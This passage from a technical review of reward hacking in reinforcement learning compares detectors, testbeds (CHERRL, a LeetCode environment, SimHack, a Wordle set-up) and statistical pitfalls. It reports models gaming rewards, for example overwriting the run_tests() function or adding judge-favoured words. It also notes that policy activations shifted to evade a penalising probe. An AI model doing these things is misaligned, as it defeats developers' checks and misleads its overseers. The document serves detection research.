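Optimiser state takes a lot of storage. Adam's two moments for a 4-billion-parameter model take about 32 GB per checkpoint, so 20 checkpoints take about 640 GB, excluding the weights. A team short of storage could save the moments at only a few checkpoints and log their norms at every step. Training only a small adapter, a set of extra weights attached to a frozen model, shrinks the optimiser state itself.

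A team can rerun training from a checkpoint to log what it missed the first time, but this is a poor substitute for logging during the original run. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order on the second run, and the tiny rounding difference that results can change a sampled token, after which the two runs diverge.

The reference score needs enough samples to be useful. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on small-budget training, Verma (2026) recalls a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when he expanded it to 500. For a score near 50 per cent, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 independent samples and 2.2 with 500.

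### CHERRL: a known bias with a known onset

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL to solve this problem by planting the flaw themselves. One AI judge scores each answer against a rubric. A second judge checks for a chosen feature, and the policy receives

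$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The first judge's score, called the clean reward, is the reference score. On 24 sampled evaluation steps, it differed from human scores by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. They planted four biases in each: particular words (lexical), friendly closing phrases (tone), a fixed layout (format) and praise for the answer itself (self-praise). The model learned to exploit the bias in all eight runs except tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench.

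The onset rule combines two measurements. The reward gap $G(t)$ is the average difference between the biased and clean rewards at step $t$. Shortcut prevalence $M(t)$ is the percentage of answers with a biased reward of at least 0.99 that contain the feature, according to a fixed text-matching rule. The onset rule smooths both measurements over five steps, then finds the first step at which each exceeds its threshold.

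They repeat this for 12 pairs of thresholds, combining gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with prevalences of 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent. The reference onset is the most common onset step across the pairs, or the earlier step if there is a tie. The earliest and latest onsets form an interval, which was steps 91 to 95 for the lexical run on HealthBench but 301 to 443 for the format run on VerInstruct, because the format habit spread slowly.

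The gap $G(t)$ measures only how far the planted feature has spread. Subtracting the clean reward from the biased one leaves $0.5\,b$, so $G(t)$ is half the share of answers that the second judge flags. A gap of 0.08 means that 16 per cent of answers are flagged, and 0.12 means 24 per cent. Because the clean reward cancels out, the rule would give the same onset even if answers were still improving. One also needs the clean curve to see whether quality suffered.

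On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. The hacking runs ended at 44.4 for lexical bias, 43.2 for tone and 36.1 for self-praise. Two of the three finished above the starting model, so their shortfall is visible only in comparison with the unbiased run.

Five of the paper's authors also audited 120 answers from four runs, drawn equally from before, around and after the estimated onset. They rated the shortcut in each answer as absent, emerging or dominant, without seeing the training step, the reward or the estimated onset. All five agreed on 85 answers, at least four agreed on 101, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.90. This suggests that readers can recognise these shortcuts consistently, but it doesn't show that step 301 is a better onset than step 443. Independent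 auditors would also have been better than authors.

### Detectors that read the log

CHERRL's main detector is a language-model agent, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA). For each rollout, it receives the step number, prompt, answer, rubric and a rescaled total reward, but not the clean reward or the bias bonus. It can read samples, run calculations and keep notes on its hypotheses. In successful cases, it compared early and late answers, guessed at a shortcut, measured how common the shortcut was at a few checkpoints, and then searched more finely where it was rising.

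The baselines were Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) with four models, and a simpler monitor that read three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The monitor's input also included the policy's written reasoning and, in one version, the reward. All of these detectors read rollout text, so none tests detection from training statistics alone. The table gives the step at which each detector placed the onset, or a dash if it raised no alarm.

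| Detector | VerInstruct self-praise | VerInstruct lexical | VerInstruct format | HealthBench lexical | HealthBench tone | HealthBench self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference onset | 478 | 116 | 301 | 91 | 68 | 460 |
| Reference interval | 478–492 | 115–161 | 301–443 | 91–95 | 68–79 | 460–466 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 482 | 132 | 383 | 86 | 75 | 454 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 489 | 157 | 385 | 76 | 83 | 459 |
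| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 490 | 220 | 341 | 96 | 91 | 474 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 463 | 218 | 437 | 93 | 68 | 446 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 470 | 151 | 121 | 110 | 90 | 450 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 490 | 150 | 331 | 100 | 101 | 158 |
| Fixed monitor | 332 | 169 | 283 | – | – | – |
| Fixed monitor with reward | 290 | 190 | 263 | – | – | – |

The next table shows the total errors. The second column counts only steps outside the reference interval. Token counts and costs are averages over four of the six runs.

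| Detector | Total error in steps | Error outside interval | Runs missed | Tokens per run (millions) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 | 1.67 | $0.05 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 | 2.04 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 | 2.32 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 | 1.28 | $1.56 |
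| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 | 2.35 | $0.46 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 over three runs | 172 | 3 | 0.10 | $0.003 |
| Fixed monitor with reward | 300 over three runs | 255 | 3 | 0.10 | $0.003 |

The agents were clearly finding something in the individual runs, because naming the same step for all six would give a total error of at least 964, more than twice that of the worst agent. They were also fairly consistent when the researchers repeated the test, with a typical spread of 7 to 14 steps, compared with well over 100 for the fixed monitors.

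The ranking among agents is much less certain. The fairest comparison is between RHDA and Claude Code when both use Qwen3.5-plus. RHDA leads by 78 steps, but that lead comes entirely from the lexical run on VerInstruct. On the other five runs, Claude Code's total error was 94 steps and RHDA's was 104, although RHDA had less error outside the intervals. The researchers had also tried an exploratory version of their agent on that lexical run during development. RHDA's low cost comes mostly from the cheap model, since Claude Code cost about the same when it used that model.

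A detector can find the right step but misidentify the hack. On the HealthBench self-praise run, the larger RHDA model was off by only one step but described the hack as a formatting template. It also attributed the tone hack to wordiness. A developer who patched the reward based on those descriptions would have fixed the wrong thing.

The larger omission is that the detector comparison leaves out four available runs, two in which the bias was never exploited and two with no planted bias. All six runs it does include contained hacking, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have missed nothing. The agents also worked after training had finished and could read the late, obvious hacks before looking for when the hacking began. The comparison therefore gives neither a false-alarm rate nor a lead time.

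### The LeetCode environment

A second testbed has better controls. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) extends the environment in which Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite the function that ran its tests. The model solves programming problems from LeetCode. The prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, and if the model defines its own function with that name, the model's version replaces the real one. The model earns a reward of 3.0 for passing, honestly or not, and 0.5 for code that compiles.

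Nobody prompted or fine-tuned the model to cheat. In an earlier version of the environment, the untrained model cheated or tried to in only 0.09 per cent of its outputs. Each run lasts 400 steps, with 16 rollouts for each of 16 prompts, and uses 992 training problems. Another 238 problems are for evaluation, where the test function has a different name so the model can't rely on having memorised it.

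The original tests provide a reference label for every rollout, distinguishing successful hacks, failed attempts, and correct solutions that also overwrite the tests. TRACE cannot be used because the model writes no reasoning before its code.

Wong and her co-authors ran each setup with ten seeds and also trained ten runs with the loophole closed. On the standard problems, the model hacked in all ten runs with the loophole open. On an easier set, where the model started at 49 per cent correct instead of 20, it hacked in only six of ten, and the hacking started about 70 steps later on average.

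Some of that delay may come from the definition of onset. A run counts as hacking once hacks outnumber correct answers or its rate of correct answers falls below half its starting value. Under the first criterion, a model that solves half its problems needs far more hacks to qualify than one that solves a fifth. Logging the hack rate at every step would let others apply a fixed threshold.

The four easy runs that didn't hack are probably the most useful controls in either testbed. They had the same model, problems, reward code and open loophole as the six that did, and differed only in the seed. Closing the loophole gives a weaker control, because the policy can then earn reward only by solving problems. Its reward will probably rise much less, so a detector could separate these runs from the hacking runs just by flagging large rises.

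### Choosing control runs and training data

A good control run changes the policy about as much as the hacking run does. The Wordle study tried to match a benign policy to a hacking one but had difficulty finding matches, which suggests that teams should plan for several candidate control runs. They could train on an honest task that the model learns equally fast, then compare checkpoints with similar KL divergence, reward gain and response length. If a detector still separates the hacking checkpoints from the honest ones, none of those three measures explains its success.

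Detectors also need the same negative examples if anyone is to compare their scores. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small network to recognise hacks in records of command-line tasks. At a 5 per cent false-positive rate it caught 83 per cent of hacks, compared with a published 62 per cent for language-model judges. The published figure used only successful honest attempts as negatives, while the network's test also included agents that had been told to hack and didn't. On the network's own cleaned test set, a judge caught 71 per cent, which cut the lead from 21 points to 12. (The choice of judge may account for part of the change.)

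Detectors should be tested on new seeds as well as new problems, because testing only on old seeds can make a detector look more robust than it is. Wong and her co-authors trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, on the outputs of three hacking runs and used it to penalise hacks in further training. When they repeated the same three seeds, the policy's activations didn't shift to evade the probe. With seven new seeds, the activations shifted substantially, though the probe still suppressed hacking.

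The log should also record whether any detector influenced training. Wong and colleagues penalised rollouts that an AI judge flagged, and in the first three of these runs the judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent. The accuracy of three other judges, which had played no part in training, fell by 30 to 34 per cent on the same outputs. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that training statistics are also vulnerable when developers use them as penalties or to decide when to stop. A comparison of detectors should therefore use runs in which none of them affected the reward, the choice of rollouts or the stopping point.

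### False alarms add up over a run

Developers act on runs, so the false-alarm rate that matters is the share of honest runs with at least one alarm. If a detector raises a false alarm at 0.1 per cent of steps and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} = 0.63.$$

Suppose 5 per cent of runs hack and the detector catches 90 per cent of those. In 1,000 runs it raises 45 correct alarms and about 600 false ones, so only about 7 per cent of its alarms are correct. Limiting false alarms to 5 per cent of honest runs would raise the correct share to about half, but the false-alarm rate per step would have to fall to 0.005 per cent. Neighbouring steps in a real run resemble each other, so the false-alarm rate per run is usually lower than the formula gives. The only reliable way to measure the rate per run is to count alarms over whole control runs.

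Detectors that score individual rollouts need an extra rule to turn those scores into a judgement about a run. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines 92,761 rows from eleven public datasets. It is useful for comparing how well language models recognise a hack, but it doesn't include a rule for when to stop a run. A classifier with a 5 per cent false-positive rate flags about 26 of 512 honest rollouts at every step, so an alarm triggered by any single flag would be useless.

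An alarm on the share of rollouts flagged could work well. With Belenky and his co-authors' rates, a hack in 4 per cent of rollouts would raise that share from 5 to about 8 per cent, an increase of about three times the standard error for 512 independent rollouts. This assumes that the false-positive rate stays at 5 per cent while the policy changes, which needs to be checked with the control runs.

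### How many runs are enough?

If a detector catches five out of five hacking runs, the result supports a sensitivity of at least 55 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because a detector with 55 per cent sensitivity would catch all five about one time in twenty. In general, catching $n$ out of $n$ hacking runs supports a sensitivity of at least $0.05^{1/n}$ at this confidence level. Similarly, if $n$ control runs produce no alarms, the result supports a false-alarm rate of at most $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$.

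| Runs, all judged correctly | Sensitivity is at least | False-alarm rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

A 200-step run in the earlier LeetCode environment took about three hours on four H200 processors, so 59 controls would need about 700 processor-hours. That is practical for a model of this size but probably impractical for the largest ones. Adding seeds also doesn't replace testing different loopholes, because 59 runs with the same loophole would measure how well a detector finds that loophole but reveal little about how well it finds others.

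### Lead time, thresholds and simple baselines

Lead time depends on where the experimenter places the onset of hacking. CHERRL's gap thresholds correspond to 16 to 24 per cent of answers, *SimHack* uses the step at which half the rollouts hack, and the LeetCode rule depends on how many problems the model solves. An alarm at step 290 of CHERRL's format run would come 11 steps before the earliest onset in the interval and 153 steps before the latest. Reporting the lead time at several fixed hack rates would avoid this dependence. The alarm must also use only data up to the step at which it fires.

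A team comparing detectors should fix the alarm thresholds, warm-up period and onset rule before looking at the test runs. Otherwise it can try twenty thresholds on ten runs and report only the one that worked by chance. If a detector needs tuning for each new task, the team should count the tuning runs among the resources the detector requires.

Every comparison should include some simple detectors, such as ones based on the step number, mean reward, response length or KL divergence. In the earlier LeetCode environment, hacking took over at roughly step 80 to 100, so an alarm that always went off at step 60 would have caught every run about 20 to 40 steps early. It would also have gone off in every control run, and only those false alarms would show that it doesn't detect hacking. A complicated detector is useful only if it beats this alarm on both lead time and false alarms.

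### Does access to activations help?

A small experiment compared a probe with simple output checks. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on arithmetic, using a checker that also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never found this flaw by itself, so the experimenter put that wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, added an example of copying it and made the sums longer. Within about five steps, accuracy fell from 64 per cent to zero and every output was a hack.

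The probe separated hacks from honest answers with an AUC of 0.998, but it did little better than chance, at 0.565, before the model had written anything. Checking whether the output matched the hint was right every time, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98. The probability that the model assigned to its own output gave 0.91, which is some support for logging that probability for each rollout.

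The experimenter then required several lines of working, hoping to produce a hack that looked like honest reasoning, but the model learned to do the sums instead. The result comes from single runs of one tiny model, and the hack was very obvious, so it doesn't show whether probes help with subtler hacks.

Jiang and colleagues made a much larger comparison, collecting 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems. The model could edit the tests in one version of the problems and only read them in the other. Their detector, HackTrace, uses activations that the model already computes while writing code, and can also use 22 features of the finished files. The table gives the AUC for attempts at the same problem, averaged over 239 problems that were not in the training data.

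| Evidence | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 features of code structure | 0.816 | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| 22 features of the finished files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Activations only | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Activations and file features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

File features did as well as activations overall and slightly better when the model could edit the tests. Combining them reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 1.5 per cent with file features alone to 0.3 per cent, which matters if a monitor has to check millions of rollouts. These results may favour file features, because the AI judge that labelled the data also received a structural comparison of the original and final tests. The prompts included an instruction to pass "by any means necessary", so the hacks may also have been more blatant than those that emerge in ordinary training.

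Activations were more useful once the policy was penalised for detected hacks. When Jiang and his co-authors penalised hacks with a detector based on word frequencies, the policy stopped writing comments and the detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240. HackTrace, which had played no part in that run, still flagged 96 per cent of the hacks that the word detector missed. But a penalty based on the 22 file features also remained effective for 240 steps, with hacks making up only 1.2 per cent of passing solutions. Both experiments test detection on single rollouts, and neither tests whether a probe would reveal a hacking run earlier than the run's logged statistics.

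## What can a single training run show about the cause?

One training run can show that a hack is possible and at what step it appeared. It can also refute a claim that hacking always or never happens under certain conditions. Researchers need more runs to show how often a hack occurs, why it occurred, or whether a metric predicts it, because those are claims about runs in general.

### Claims that one run can settle

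*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes a run in which the company trained the billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using the word "Tuesday". The word appeared in 0.16 per cent of stories before training and in 47.7 per cent at step 100. That single run is enough to refute the claim that a hack this rare before training is too rare for reinforcement learning to find.

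A single training run is weak evidence about how often hacking occurs. By the formula used earlier for detectors, if the run shows hacking, the hacking rate is at least 5 per cent, and if it does not, the rate could be anything up to 95 per cent.

A failure to hack is also hard to explain. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to train Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Unless the prompts asked for exploits, hacking grew very slowly or not at all. The researchers suspected that Qwen 3 models don't readily generalize hacking across coding problems.

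However, Qwen3-4B hacked in all ten of Wong and colleagues' runs on their standard LeetCode problems, so the model family can learn to hack. One trick worked on every LeetCode problem, whereas each of EleutherAI's exploits needed a different trick. The environment could therefore explain the difference just as well as the model does.

A fine-tuning experiment gives EleutherAI's explanation some support. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20b were first trained to imitate 13 kinds of exploit. When asked to look for exploits of 13 new kinds, each model found about 35 per cent of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 per cent and Qwen less than 5 per cent. The experiment compares the two models on the same problems, but it doesn't show whether GPT-OSS would have hacked in the reinforcement-learning runs where Qwen didn't.

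### How much do runs of the same recipe differ?

Researchers studied variation between seeds in ordinary neural-network training before they studied it in reward hacking. In *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained networks repeatedly with different seeds and logged statistics such as the norm, mean and variance of the weights. They fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics. In this kind of model, a run moves between a few unobserved states with certain probabilities, and each state has its own typical values of the statistics. Some runs passed through "detour" states, which were associated with slower convergence.

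The states summarise the logs, so they can show that slow runs looked different but not what slowed them down. Labelling a state as hacking or honest requires outside information, as it does for anything else computed from a log.

Wong and her co-authors' runs on easier LeetCode problems show how misleading a single training run can be. Six of the ten runs hacked the reward, which is compatible with a true rate from 26 to 88 per cent. Continuing the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps changed hacking on test problems only slightly, so the other four weren't just slow. A developer might test a useless remedy on these problems by comparing one treated run with one untreated run. If each has a 60 per cent chance of hacking, there is a 24 per cent chance that only the untreated run hacks, which would make the remedy appear to work.

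Even ten seeds leave some doubt about whether difficulty matters. If it had no effect, all four non-hacking runs would fall in the easy group by chance about 4 per cent of the time, and they would all fall in the same group, easy or hard, about 9 per cent of the time. The average delay of 70 steps on the easy set is stronger evidence of an effect, with a reported p-value below 0.001.

*SimHack* measured the spread on a larger scale, with 325 runs of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B over 33 recipes. A recipe is the starting model, the problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate. Most runs used the loophole that lets the model overwrite its test function. In 20 runs, the model could instead pass by hard-coding the answers to examples in the prompt.

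The researchers had ten runs for each of eight of the Qwen3-4B recipes. For each recipe, they randomly split the runs into two groups of five, used one group's median onset to predict the other's, and repeated this 100 times. The average error was 23.5 per cent, or about 24 steps for an onset at step 100. Since the runs in a recipe shared even the order of the problems, this error came from chance events such as which rollouts the policy sampled. If onsets are roughly normally distributed, predicting from one run instead of five would raise the error to about 35 per cent.

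The paper's simulator did better, with an error of 11.3 per cent. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that the policy answers correctly, hacks or does something else. At each simulated step it draws rollouts from those probabilities, computes their advantages as GRPO would, and updates the probabilities on every problem, including those outside the batch. Let $\Delta_t$ be the change since the start in the log-odds of correct answers and of hacks, both relative to other outputs. Leaving out a term that smooths the updates, the rule is

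$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1+\eta_t A_t)\odot\Delta_t + \eta_t b_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. $A_t$ amplifies or shrinks changes that have already happened, while $b_t$ adds new ones. Both depend on what happened in the batch, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on another.

The researchers fitted this rule to ten runs of the 0.6B model and simulated each 4B recipe 100 times. The table gives the error in the median onset.

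| Qwen3-4B recipe | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random order 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Hack-prone problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Hack-prone problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |

The zeros probably mean that hacking rarely reached half of the rollouts at the lower learning rate, because *SimHack* uses the final step as the onset for runs that never reach that level. Excluding the recipe with the lower learning rate, the averages are 12.9 per cent for the simulator and 26.9 per cent for the real runs.

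Chance affects the real-run prediction twice, because five runs produce it and another five test it. The simulator's prediction comes from 100 simulations, so chance has little effect on the prediction itself. If the medians vary roughly normally, even a perfect forecast of the true median would miss the held-out median by about 17 per cent. The simulator's error was only 11.3 per cent, which probably reflects some luck and is unsurprising with eight recipes.

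The simulator learns from rollouts that somebody has already labelled as hacks, so it isn't a detector based on training statistics. It also takes more compute than it first appears to. The ten reference runs took about 133 A100-hours, compared with 49 for an average 4B run, but the researchers also sampled each of the 992 problems 1,024 times to measure the starting behaviour. That added about a million rollouts, as many as ten 400-step runs generate. A team would save compute overall only by comparing many recipes for the same starting model.

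### Two results that didn't last

In *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, the author wanted a hacker that still won most of its games. One candidate, which the author certified as a hacker, imitated a scripted player that exploited the proxy for four turns and then tried to win. It solved 76.7 per cent of its games, its proxy score rose, and its true score fell by 0.051 relative to the common ancestor.

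The author then found that the policies had played different secret words. One random-number generator chose both the words and the guesses, so policies that took different numbers of turns soon drew different words. The author fixed this by giving every policy the same list of 200 words. The candidate's weights had failed to save, so the author retrained it from the same recipe. The true score changed by −0.002 in this second run and by +0.002 in a third.

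The author attributes the first result to the winner's curse, in which candidates that pass a noisy test tend to be those the noise favored. This is plausible given the size of the noise. If the true score of one game has a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two separate sets of 200 games has a standard error of 0.03, so a difference of −0.051 is less than two standard errors from zero.

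The author changed the evaluation and retrained the model at the same time. The first model may really have played worse than its two successors, and nobody can check this without its weights. Running the old weights through the new evaluation would have isolated the effect of the evaluation.

Another run seemed to start hacking and then stop. It used GRPO with a proxy that added up reward over turns, so dragging out a game increased the reward. A realistic exploiter could score 3.2 to 3.4 per game, compared with 2.0 to 2.1 for a fast solver. The average game lasted 5.38 turns around group 60 of training and 6.00, the maximum, around group 80, while the training reward rose from 2.212 to 2.750. By group 100, they had fallen back to 3.75 turns and 1.731. In the final evaluation, the proxy score was 0.405, compared with 0.407 for the ancestor, so checking only at the end would have found no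 hacking.

In the author's training set-up, a group is eight games with the same secret word, and 5.38, 6.00 and 3.75 could each be an average over eight games. If each figure describes a single group, a hard word followed by an easy one could explain part of the rise and fall. Evaluating saved checkpoints from groups 60 and 80 on the common list of words would show whether the difference remains when the words are the same.

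Another run, without the KL penalty, tested the suspicion that the penalty had pulled the policy back. That run didn't end in hacking either. It shows that removing the penalty isn't always enough to cause hacking, but it can't show whether removing it makes hacking more likely.

### Does a hack's starting frequency determine when it emerges?

Prime Intellect argues that the frequency of a hack before training can predict whether the hack will emerge. Its evidence is the story-writing experiment with six hidden words, each tested in a separate run.

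| Hidden word | Frequency before training | Steps until half of stories contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

More frequent words took off sooner. Prime Intellect also says that above 1 per cent, each doubling of frequency saves three to five steps, while below 1 per cent the relationship flattens. The estimate of three to five steps depends on three words, one of which was over the threshold before training began. The flattening doesn't fit the table, where "Tuesday" is half as frequent as "copper" and took more than twice as long to take off.

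The frequencies of the rare words are also very uncertain. All six percentages match whole numbers of occurrences in 640 stories (1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535). If Prime Intellect measured them this way, "Tuesday" and "ocean" differ by two stories. One occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true frequency between 0.004 and 0.87 per cent, and three occurrences with a frequency between 0.10 and 1.4 per cent.

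The words differ in more than frequency. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, for example as a copper key. Training on "Tuesday" changed the stories themselves, with "iron" becoming more common by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12. A word that suits the topic is probably both more frequent before training and easier to add, so the experiment can't separate the effect of starting frequency from that of fit.

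Another experiment in the same post shows that frequency isn't the whole explanation. The hidden word was always "silver" and the prompts were identical, but the visible reward for following writing rules varied. When the model had to satisfy every rule to earn any visible reward, which it almost never did, "silver" reached half of the outputs at step 38. It took 47 steps when only the easiest rule counted, which the model already satisfied, and 77 when the reward averaged seven rules and could improve gradually. Prime Intellect suggests that the hack spreads fastest when the intended task offers little to learn. This is plausible, but the post gives one onset per setting and doesn't report variation across seeds, so the smaller differences may be noise.

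*SimHack* adds counter-evidence from runs with repeated seeds. A policy with a higher hacking rate before training could take substantially longer to reach onset, and changing the learning rate, problem order or number of rollouts moved the onset even when the starting policy stayed the same. The researchers also used the simulator to select four problem orders they had designed. These delayed the real onset by an average of 96.6 per cent compared with four baseline orders of the same problems. The winner's curse can't explain this delay, because the researchers tested the selected orders with new runs.

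The two sets of results are compatible if starting frequency is one cause among several. *SimHack*'s simulator itself uses each problem's starting hack rate as an input. A developer could reasonably expect the more frequent of two similar exploits to spread first under the same training recipe, but couldn't predict from the frequency when either would spread.

### Do hacks that accompany success spread sooner?

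Wang and colleagues propose a different explanation for their CHERRL runs, in which they planted known biases in an AI judge. They argue that the policy discovers a bias sooner if the feature that the judge favors already tends to appear in good answers, because rewarding those answers also reinforces the feature.

They measure this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, counting an answer as successful if its clean reward exceeds 0.5. Let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be the numbers of successful answers with and without the feature, and $f_1$ and $f_0$ the same numbers for the rest. Then

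$$\text{OR} = \frac{s_1/s_0}{f_1/f_0}.$$

If a friendly closing phrase appears in 10 per cent of successful answers and 5 per cent of unsuccessful ones, the odds ratio is 2.1. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

| Dataset | Bias | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
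| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

A higher ratio goes with an earlier onset in both datasets. The three runs in each dataset can come in six orders, so if the order were random, both datasets would match the prediction with probability 1/36, about 3 per cent. That is suggestive, but the comparison leaves out tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, where the policy never exploited the bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that those features were too rare in those datasets. If rarity can prevent a hack, it can presumably also delay one, so it may explain the timing of the other six onsets.

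The odds ratios may be imprecise. If a feature appears in only 50 of the early answers and half of those succeed, an odds ratio of 0.9 has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.5 to 1.6 under the usual approximation for rare features, which would be too wide to rank most of these biases.

The size of the effect is a further reason for doubt. Suppose half of the answers without the feature succeed, and each success earns one point of reward. For the lexical bias, with an odds ratio of 1.09, adding the feature raises the success rate to 52 per cent, so with the planted bonus of 0.5 it adds about 0.52 to the expected reward. For self-praise on VerInstruct, with an odds ratio of 0.53, the success rate falls to 35 per cent and the feature adds about 0.35. The incentive is therefore 1.5 times as strong for the lexical bias, but self-praise took four times as long to emerge. Differences in starting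 frequency could easily account for the rest of the gap, since a policy has to sample a feature before training can reinforce it.

The onsets came in the same order when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 in some of the runs. This makes it less likely that the order depends on one particular bonus, but it doesn't test the proposed cause, because the researchers didn't vary the association between the feature and success.

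The paper's explanation for why hacks spread at different speeds has a similar weakness. In five of the six runs, the feature became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps of onset. The format bias spread more slowly. When asked to produce each feature directly, Qwen3-4B managed the format in 66 per cent of attempts and the other features in at least 95 per cent. Difficulty is a sensible explanation for the slow spread, but the evidence for it comes from only one slow run.

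### Early-warning signals and runs chosen for their ending

A developer might hope to predict hacking without knowing its cause. Ecologists have tried something similar with lakes and fisheries, which can collapse suddenly after a long period of slow decline. As such a system approaches a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. A simple model is

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + e_t,$$

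where $x_t$ is the distance from equilibrium, $e_t$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and $a$ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. The variance of $x$ is $\sigma^2/(1-a^2)$, and its autocorrelation, the correlation between successive values, is $a$. As $a$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance grows from $1.3\sigma^2$ to $5.3\sigma^2$. Rising variance and autocorrelation can therefore be early warnings of a collapse.

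This theory probably does not apply to reward hacking. In the two-action example, nothing pushes the policy back after it moves towards the exploit, so there is no recovery to slow down. A KL penalty does push it back, but the penalty's weight normally stays constant as onset approaches.

Ordinary learning can also produce this signal. If the pass rate rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.4 over 20 steps without reward hacking, with 256 independent rollouts per step, the measured autocorrelation in that window is about 0.7. Researchers usually subtract the trend first, but the result then depends on how they estimate the trend.

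Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, identified a problem that would remain even if the theory applied. They simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point but sometimes collapsed by chance. When they selected only the simulations that collapsed, the usual warning signals appeared more often than they should have. A chance collapse typically needs several shocks in the same direction, which looks like rising autocorrelation.

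A signal that appears before most cases of reward hacking can still be a poor predictor of it if the signal is also common in honest runs. Suppose variance rises beforehand in 90 per cent of hacking runs and at some point in 60 per cent of honest ones. If one run in ten involves hacking, a run whose variance rises has only a 14 per cent chance of being a hacking run. A researcher who examined only hacking runs would see the 90 per cent and might think the signal was excellent. This is a form of the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence.

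Prime Intellect's variance result shows why the selection matters. In every hacking run it examined, the variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked within two steps of "liftoff", the point where the word passed 50 per cent and stayed there. The variance of any yes-or-no reward peaks at 50 per cent, so the peak and liftoff coincide by definition. The peak therefore gives no advance warning, and an honest skill that spreads from rare to common would produce the same peak.

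Boettiger and Hastings note that experiments with replicates avoid the selection problem. For reward hacking, this means training with several random seeds, keeping every run, and computing the signal at the same steps in each run, whether or not it later hacks.

Several cases within one run cannot replace several runs. For example, the 16 cases in EleutherAI's test of early trends came from only three fine-tuned models. Cases from the same model share its training data and seed, so the evidence is closer to three independent observations than to 16.

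### Branching from a checkpoint

A researcher can test whether a factor causes hacking by saving a run partway through, copying it, and changing only that factor in some of the copies.

1. Save the weights, the optimiser state and the position in the data at a chosen step.
2. Continue several unchanged copies with different seeds.
3. Continue as many changed copies with the same set of seeds, for example with a larger KL penalty.
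4. Compare how many copies hack in each set, and when.

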